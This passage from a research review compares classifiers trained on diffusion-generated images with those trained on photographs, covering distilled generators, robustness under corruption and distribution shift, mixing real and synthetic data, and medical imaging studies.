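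The "fast version" in the table is made by distillation, in which developers train a copy of the full model, called the student, to finish a picture in a few large steps instead of dozens of small ones. Generating a large training set then takes much less computation. People usually judge the student by how good its individual pictures look, so it can score well even if it produces much the same picture every time.

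Every distilled version in the table trained worse classifiers than its full model, even when the full model used its usual guidance. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found that each of the three fast versions they tested did worse than the corresponding full model. Generating more images did not help the released fast version of FLUX.2-klein, which gave 8.4% accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with either 100 or 1,281 images per class.

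Since the damage happens early, Bartkowiak and colleagues retrained only the student's first step:

1. Run the full model without guidance from random noise to a chosen intermediate state, in which the picture is still partly noise. Save the noise, the prompt and the result. They prepared 16,000 such examples.
2. Train a small correction to the student, so that its first step jumps from the same noise directly to the saved state.
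3. When generating new images, use the correction for the first step only, then switch it off and let the unchanged student finish.

The table gives ResNet-50 accuracy on all 1,000 classes, with 1,281 generated images per class.

| | FLUX.2-klein | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast version as released | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| Fast version with adapted first step | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Full model, no guidance | 37.2% | 44.1% |

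For FLUX.2-klein, the correction recovered 90% of the difference between the released student and its full model. The adapted student needs two steps per image. Generating the whole set with it took about 41 hours on one H100 GPU, including preparation, compared with about 203 hours for the full model.

The study also provides the best causal evidence on the effect of guidance. In a smaller test with 100 classes, training the correction towards states from the full model with its default guidance, instead of unguided states, reduced accuracy from 43.2% to 20.1%, with everything else kept the same.

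### Old and new generators compared again

Together, the two studies give convincing evidence that clean, attractive pictures can be poor training data, and that sampling choices that reduce variety are much of the reason. They agree less on whether newer generators are inherently worse. On all 1,000 classes without guidance, Stable Diffusion 2.1 beats FLUX.2-klein by 6.9 points, so something other than guidance and distillation must explain the gap, though the ranking changes with the details of the test.

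| Test, both full models unguided | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FLUX.2-klein |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 44.1% | 37.2% |
| 100 classes | 49.8% | 45.1% |
| 100 classes, Adamkiewicz and colleagues' training recipe | 39.7% | 41.1% |
| 200 classes | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| 100 classes, captions of real photographs | 53.5% | 63.0% |

The newer model does better in three of the five comparisons. With captions of real photographs its lead is almost ten points, so its results seem to depend more on the information in the prompt. Descriptions that a language model wrote without seeing any photographs did not work as well as these captions. They lowered the unguided FLUX.2-klein to 42.9%, although they raised its fast version from 17.1% to 37.9%.

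Nobody has explained why the order changes. The generators differ in architecture, training images, captions and later tuning, and neither study trained a generator with only one of these changed. It is also unclear why the studies disagree about how far Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores below version 1.5. Adamkiewicz and colleagues report a gap of 15 points, and Bartkowiak and colleagues report less than 3 points at the same guidance scale, but the studies used different classes, prompts and training recipes.

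The role of texture is also unsettled. Bartkowiak and colleagues compared 186 generated sets and found no link between a set's accuracy and its share of high-frequency detail (the rank correlation within generator families was 0.01). The amount of fine detail is therefore a poor guide to which sets are useful. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because an image can have the right amount of fine detail and still have the wrong texture.

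Recall was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.87. It resembles coverage, but it draws the neighbourhoods around the generated images and counts how many real images fall inside them. If the generated images are nearly identical, their neighbourhoods are tiny, so recall drops more sharply than coverage when variety is lacking. Recall was below 1% for the released FLUX.2-klein student, 28% after adaptation and 49% for the unguided full model. Coverage had a correlation of only 0.30 when computed from the same DINOv3 features and 0.63 when computed from CLIP's. Standard FID could be badly misleading. Removing guidance from Stable Diffusion 2.1 worsened its FID from 28.0 to 50.2, while accuracy rose by 20 points.

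### Learning features and learning classes

A classifier trained on even the best of these sets performed far worse than one trained on photographs. This doesn't necessarily contradict the StableRep and SynCLR results, because the studies measured different things. StableRep and SynCLR used generated images only to learn features, then trained a linear probe on real, labelled photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained the whole classifier on generated images, so its final layer also had to learn the boundaries between classes from them.

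Bartkowiak and colleagues measured both with the same networks. They froze the ResNet-50s trained on 100 classes, then trained linear probes on real images from other datasets.

| Training images (500 per class) | Own 100 classes, no probe | Food | Cars | Pets | The other 900 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 77.1% | 50.3% | 24.4% | 70.1% | 33.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, no guidance | 49.8% | 51.0% | 28.6% | 67.9% | 33.3% |
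| FLUX.2-klein, no guidance | 45.1% | 45.1% | 23.7% | 65.9% | 30.1% |
| FLUX.2-klein, fast version | 17.1% | 31.9% | 11.9% | 38.5% | 15.3% |

The network trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures was 27 points worse as a classifier than the one trained on photographs, but its features were about as good. This agrees with what Sariyildiz and colleagues found in 2022, and it suggests that much of the loss lies in the final layer, which a user with some labelled photographs can retrain. The network trained on pictures from the fast version, however, had clearly worse features on all four tests. The photographs in this comparison were an ordinary sample of ImageNet. Geng and colleagues' control would instead use photographs retrieved from Stable Diffusion's training set, which might well have given better features than either the ImageNet photographs or the generated pictures.

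## Synthetic-trained models under shift, and mixing synthetic with real images

Networks can learn good features from generated images, but most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary test photographs. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, examined how such networks behave on altered and unusual pictures. (This is not the team that tested robust fine-tuning with few labels, whose first author is also called Singh.) They compared nine models trained on real images with four trained only on generated ones:

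- **Two ordinary classifiers.** One is the ResNet-50 that Sariyildiz and colleagues trained on a generated copy of ImageNet. The other is a vision transformer (ViT-B) trained on 16 million generated images.
- **SynCLR**, the self-supervised encoder that learned from 600 million generated images. To classify with it, the team trained a linear probe on real ImageNet photographs.
- **Synthetic CLIP**, a CLIP model that learned from 371 million generated images and their captions. The team used it zero-shot.

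### Shape, background and setting

Shape bias measures whether a network names an object by its outline or by its surface. The test has about 1,200 pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

The synthetic-only models generally had a stronger shape bias than the models trained on photographs, and synthetic CLIP had the strongest of all thirteen. Researchers often see this as a good sign, because people also rely on shape and earlier work linked shape bias to robustness against corruptions. But Singh and colleagues point out that the bias may arise because generated images have too little variety of texture for a network to learn from. The faulty textures that Adamkiewicz and colleagues found make this plausible.

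The background test uses objects cut out of their photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The background gap is a model's accuracy with backgrounds from the object's own class minus its accuracy with backgrounds from other classes. A third test uses 21,000 photographs labelled by place, weather and time of day. The score is a model's accuracy on photographs with two unusual attributes divided by its accuracy on photographs with none.

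| Model | Training images | Background gap (lower is better) | Accuracy retained in unusual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Real | 5.7 points | 38.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Generated | 8.5 points | 44.5% |
| ViT-B | Real | 7.9 points | 49.7% |
| ViT-B | Generated | 5.4 points | 50.3% |
| MoCo v3 (self-supervised) | Real | 9.5 points | 45.0% |
| DINOv2 | Real | 6.0 points | 54.5% |
| SynCLR | Generated | 6.2 points | 58.4% |
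| CLIP | Real | 5.9 points | 63.1% |
| Synthetic CLIP | Generated | 5.3 points | 54.4% |

Apart from the ResNet-50, the synthetic-only models handled background changes about as well as the others. But the background gap doesn't include accuracy lost to the cutting and pasting itself, which was greater for the weaker synthetic-only models. With matching backgrounds, the ResNet-50 trained on generated images fell from 66.4% accuracy to 44.4%, while the one trained on photographs fell from 95.4% to 87.0%. In unusual settings, SynCLR retained more accuracy than every real-trained model except CLIP.

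Most of the synthetic-only models were also well calibrated on ImageNet, but less so on ImageNet-A. Another test measured, by AUC, how well a model's confidence separates ImageNet photographs from pictures of unrelated scenes and species. SynCLR scored 0.88, between MoCo v3 (0.87) and DINOv2 (0.91). The ViT-B scored 0.84 when trained on photographs and 0.74 when trained on generated images.

### Noise, blur and compression

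The clearest weakness appeared when the team corrupted the test photographs. Five of the ten corruptions come from ImageNet-C and treat the image as flat: shot noise, motion blur, snow, pixelation and JPEG compression. The other five account for the distance to each part of the scene, so fog, for example, thickens with distance. The table gives the share of its normal accuracy that each model retained.

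| Model | Ordinary accuracy | All ten corruptions | Five pixel-level | Five depth-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, real | 80.1% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 72.1% |
| ResNet-50, generated | 42.9% | 33.5% | 15.0% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B, real | 76.8% | 69.7% | 65.1% | 74.4% |
| ViT-B, generated | 51.0% | 49.8% | 42.4% | 57.1% |
| MoCo v3, real | 76.7% | 70.8% | 65.8% | 75.8% |
| DINOv2, real | 84.5% | 83.9% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
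| SynCLR, generated | 80.5% | 62.0% | 50.2% | 73.8% |
| CLIP, real | 68.3% | 66.8% | 59.4% | 74.2% |
| Synthetic CLIP, generated | 55.1% | 42.6% | 31.5% | 53.8% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that synthetic-only models are much less robust to common corruptions. Retained accuracy probably exaggerates the difference, because it tends to be lower for less accurate models. The three models with the lowest retained accuracy in the table are also the three least accurate.

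SynCLR allows a better comparison because its ordinary accuracy is almost the same as that of the ResNet-50 trained on photographs. It retained 22 points less than DINOv2 but only four less than this ResNet-50. That four-point gap comes entirely from the pixel-level corruptions, and SynCLR did slightly better on the depth-aware ones. MoCo v3 is a closer match in other ways, since it has the same architecture as SynCLR and also learned without labels. It retained nine points more than SynCLR overall but only two more on the depth-aware corruptions. Both comparisons suggest that SynCLR is mostly vulnerable to pixel-level corruptions. They also slightly favor generated images, because SynCLR's probe learned from real photographs.

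Fan and colleagues trained CLIP models with the same recipe on real, generated or mixed images, so comparing these models is the fairest test of the training images' effect. Singh and colleagues tested the models only on pixel-level corruption.

| Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Retained under corruption | Retained in unusual settings | Shape bias | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
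| 64 million real | 55% | 44% | 52% | 51% | 0.22 |
| 64 million mixed | 56% | 46% | 61% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 371 million real | 66% | 52% | 61% | 52% | 0.14 |
| 371 million generated | 55% | 31% | 54% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 371 million mixed | 66% | 52% | 61% | 60% | 0.11 |

When both were trained on 371 million images, the real-trained model retained 21 points more than the synthetic-only one. The model trained on 64 million photographs has the same ordinary accuracy as the synthetic-only model but still retained 13 points more. Lower accuracy therefore explains some, but not most, of synthetic CLIP's weakness. The synthetic-only model also has the stronger shape bias, so a strong shape bias evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to corruptions.

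Singh and colleagues suggest that real image collections contain many noisy, blurred and compressed photographs, while generated ones do not. Their results with different prompts support this. A ViT-B trained on 16 million images retained 42% of its accuracy under corruption with class names as prompts, 44% with captions, and 54% with a list of 80 templates written for CLIP. That list includes prompts for blurry, pixelated and JPEG-corrupted photos, so exposure to those kinds of damage seems a simpler explanation than the greater variety of the pictures, which the team credits.

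The synthetic-only models were also more vulnerable to deliberate attacks. When an attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, the ViT-B trained on photographs retained 35.7% of its accuracy, while the one trained on generated images retained 17.4%. Generated images can still help against attacks when training is designed for it. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that the top models against attacks on RobustBench, a public ranking, all used generated data. The top models against corruptions instead relied on rule-based changes to their training images, and the paper notes that few studies had looked closely at how generated data affects corruption robustness.

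A weakness to simulated corruptions matters in practice to the extent that it predicts failures on real images. For street scenes, the link seems to be strong. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared segmentation networks on simulated corruptions and on photographs taken in bad weather, and found that average performance on the two was strongly correlated. Taori and colleagues had found only a weak link between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2, but ImageNetV2 is a new set of Flickr photographs, which is a very different shift from fog.

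### New photographs and drawings

The audit has little on natural shifts. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reports accuracy on four of the usual test sets for classifiers trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its method starts with a fixed set of generated images and adds more whenever accuracy stops rising. The new images are ones on which the current classifier is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its answer,

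H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y),

where p(y) is the probability it gives to class y. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% has 0.06. While generating a picture, the method nudges it in the direction that raises H. With 640,000 such images, a classifier did better on ImageNet than with 13 million images generated in the ordinary way. Too strong a nudge lowered accuracy, probably because it produced misleading pictures.

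| Training images (1,000 classes) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million photographs | 82.6% | 70.9% | 29.4% | 32.5% | 44.6% |
| 64 million generated, fixed set | 54% | 46.0% | 9.4% | 32.4% | 52.5% |
| 9.1 million generated, hard examples | 55.1% | 49.3% | 13.4% | 36.0% | 57.2% |

Even the better synthetic-only classifier was 22 points behind on ImageNetV2 and 16 behind on ImageNet-A. It was ahead on sketches and other renditions, again probably because Stable Diffusion's training data includes drawings.

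Measuring effective robustness would make this classifier look better. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 41.0% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model that scores 55.1% on ImageNet, and this classifier scores about eight points above that prediction. It still misclassifies half of the new photographs, and using ImageNet as the ordinary test set probably inflates the eight-point gap, as it does for zero-shot CLIP.

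### Adding generated images to photographs

Most users can train on both real and generated images. In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same 80 CLIP templates and added the resulting 1.3 million images to ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. The table gives their results for one network, a ResNeXt-50.

| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R |
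|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.4% | 68.5% | 40.6% | 25.0% | 42.2% |
| Generated | 32.4% | 26.2% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 37.4% |
| Both | 78.4% | 66.5% | 39.4% | 40.1% | 56.2% |
| Photographs, plus images from a generator fine-tuned on ImageNet | 78.0% | 66.0% | 37.5% | 28.2% | 41.5% |

Adding generated images raised accuracy on drawings and other renditions by 14 to 15 points and cost nothing on ImageNet. It didn't help on the new photographs of ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. (Averaged over five architectures, there was a gain of about one point on ObjectNet.)

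The templates explain much of this pattern, because they include prompts for sketches, paintings, cartoons, sculptures and tattoos as well as photographs. When Bansal and Grover fine-tuned the generator to make its pictures more like ImageNet's, most of the gain on sketches and all of the gain on ImageNet-R disappeared. In a smaller test with 100 classes, the single prompt "a photo of a [class name]" raised accuracy on sketches from 28.6% to 35.7%, while all 80 templates raised it to 48.4%. Roughly a third of the improvement therefore came without prompting for drawings, although Stable Diffusion may sometimes produce drawings when prompted for a photo.

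Data augmentation can produce such gains without a text-to-image model. In the same 100-class setting, DeepAugment, which distorts the existing photographs, reached 45.2% on sketches. A generator trained only on ImageNet brought no improvement on sketches, which suggests that Stable Diffusion's benefit came from the much larger collection of images it was trained on.

Bansal and Grover also tested the most severe level of ImageNet-C. The classifier trained on the mixture scored 21.8%, the one trained only on photographs scored 20.5%, and the one trained only on generated images scored 3.3%. They report an effective robustness of 25.5 points for the last classifier, so their fitted line must have predicted an accuracy of −22.2%. A straight line fitted without a logit transform can fall below zero when it is extended far beyond the models used to fit it, so this effective robustness means very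 little.

Mixing can also help during fine-tuning. *CNS-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark of generated images that change gradually, for instance in style. It reports that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of generated and ImageNet images improved its accuracy on a shifted set of real images, with no significant drop in ImageNet accuracy.

### How many generated images to add

Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, fine-tuned Google's Imagen generator on ImageNet and used it to double the size of the training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.8 points for all twelve classifiers they tested. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.4% with photographs alone to 78.1% with one generated image per photograph. The gain had vanished by four generated images per photograph, and accuracy was down to 73.7% at nine. With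 images of 64 × 64 pixels, accuracy kept rising up to nine per photograph. Azizi and colleagues suspect that a bias in the generator's larger images explains the decline. They did not test under shift, and Bansal and Grover's results with a fine-tuned generator are a reason not to expect much improvement there.

In Singh and colleagues' comparison, the mixed CLIP models were trained on the same total number of images as the real-only models, with generated images replacing some of the photographs. At 371 million images, the mixed model matched the real-only one in ordinary accuracy and in robustness to corruption and unusual settings. It was better calibrated and had a stronger shape bias. Replacing all the photographs, however, lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points and retained accuracy under corruption by 21 points. At 64 million images, mixing raised retained accuracy in unusual settings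 from 52% to 61%.

### A reason to keep some photographs

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, study when a low error on synthetic images guarantees a low error on real ones. They consider two classes and assume that real and synthetic images follow the same labelling rule. In the simplest case, each image has one certain label and no kind of image is more than C times as common among real images as among the training images. Then

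real error ≤ C × error on images like the training ones.

If C is 5 and the classifier gets 2% of synthetic images wrong, it gets at most 10% of real ones wrong. But if the generator never produces some kind of real image, no finite C exists, and even unlimited synthetic data cannot constrain how the classifier labels images of that kind. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier can then be almost perfect on synthetic images and almost always wrong on the missing kind. This can happen even when every synthetic image is extremely close to a real one.

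They also built such a classifier, using 32,200 images that four recent generators had made as counterparts to ImageNet photographs. Its error was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. This was a deliberate worst case, and among networks trained in the ordinary way, those with lower errors on synthetic images tended to have lower errors on real ones. A guarantee is also possible again if the classifier cannot change its answer abruptly between similar images. That guarantee depends on how many real images lie too far from any synthetic one, which is close to what coverage measures.

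The inequality gives an argument for mixing synthetic and real images. If half of the training images are real photographs from the setting where the classifier will be used, no kind of real image can be more than twice as common in use as in training, so C is at most 2 whatever the generator leaves out. The argument fails under distribution shift, because photographs from one hospital may not cover the images seen at another. Odunlami and colleagues recommend thorough validation on real data.

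### Medical images

Hospitals are particularly interested in synthetic images because patient data are private and some diseases are rare. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 studies from 2020 to 2025 that trained diagnostic algorithms on such images. Most of the studies involved X-rays, MRI or CT.

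For segmentation, such as outlining a tumour, the usual measure is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (correctly marked area) / (marked area + true area).

Training only on synthetic images lowered the Dice score by a median of 10.2% compared with training on real images. If a tumour covers 100 pixels and a network marks 80, of which 72 are right, the Dice score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80), or 0.80. A relative drop of 10.2% would lower this to about 0.72.

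Adding synthetic images to real ones usually helped classification a little. The median relative gain was 4.3% for accuracy, which would take a classifier from 80% to 83.4%, and 5.3% for recall. For segmentation, the median gain in Dice was only 1.2%. The review suggests this is because a synthetic image for segmentation has to match its outline exactly, which is harder than showing the right disease.

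The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Each comparison was made within one study using the same task, dataset and algorithm, which rules out many other explanations. But more than 80% of the studies did not fully report their sample sizes and the spread of their results, so the reviewers could not weight them by precision or combine them in a meta-analysis. The medians give small and large experiments equal weight, and one study could supply several data points. Journals may also have published successes more readily than failures.

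The reviewers judged only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) to have a low risk of bias. One concern was poor separation between the images used to build a generator and those used for validation. If a generator is trained on images of the test patients, the images it produces can pass on information about them. The 38% is a rough figure because the two reviewers gave the same rating only 55% of the time before discussing their disagreements.

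The review also provides limited evidence about newer generators, because three quarters of its studies used generative adversarial networks, an older technology, and only 28 used diffusion models. It doesn't group results by whether the test images came from a new hospital, so it provides little evidence about distribution shift. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) study shift more directly in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They used diffusion models to add examples of rare conditions and underrepresented groups to real training sets, and report that this made classifiers fairer under shift.

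Synthetic images may be able to replace real ones altogether in some narrow tasks. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* covers microscopy, which the review excluded, and describes classifiers that distinguish types of leukaemia from each other and from healthy marrow. The researchers replaced the real training images with synthetic ones in steps of 10%, and accuracy on real patients stayed stable throughout. However, the classifiers were already pretrained, and each distinguished only two classes.
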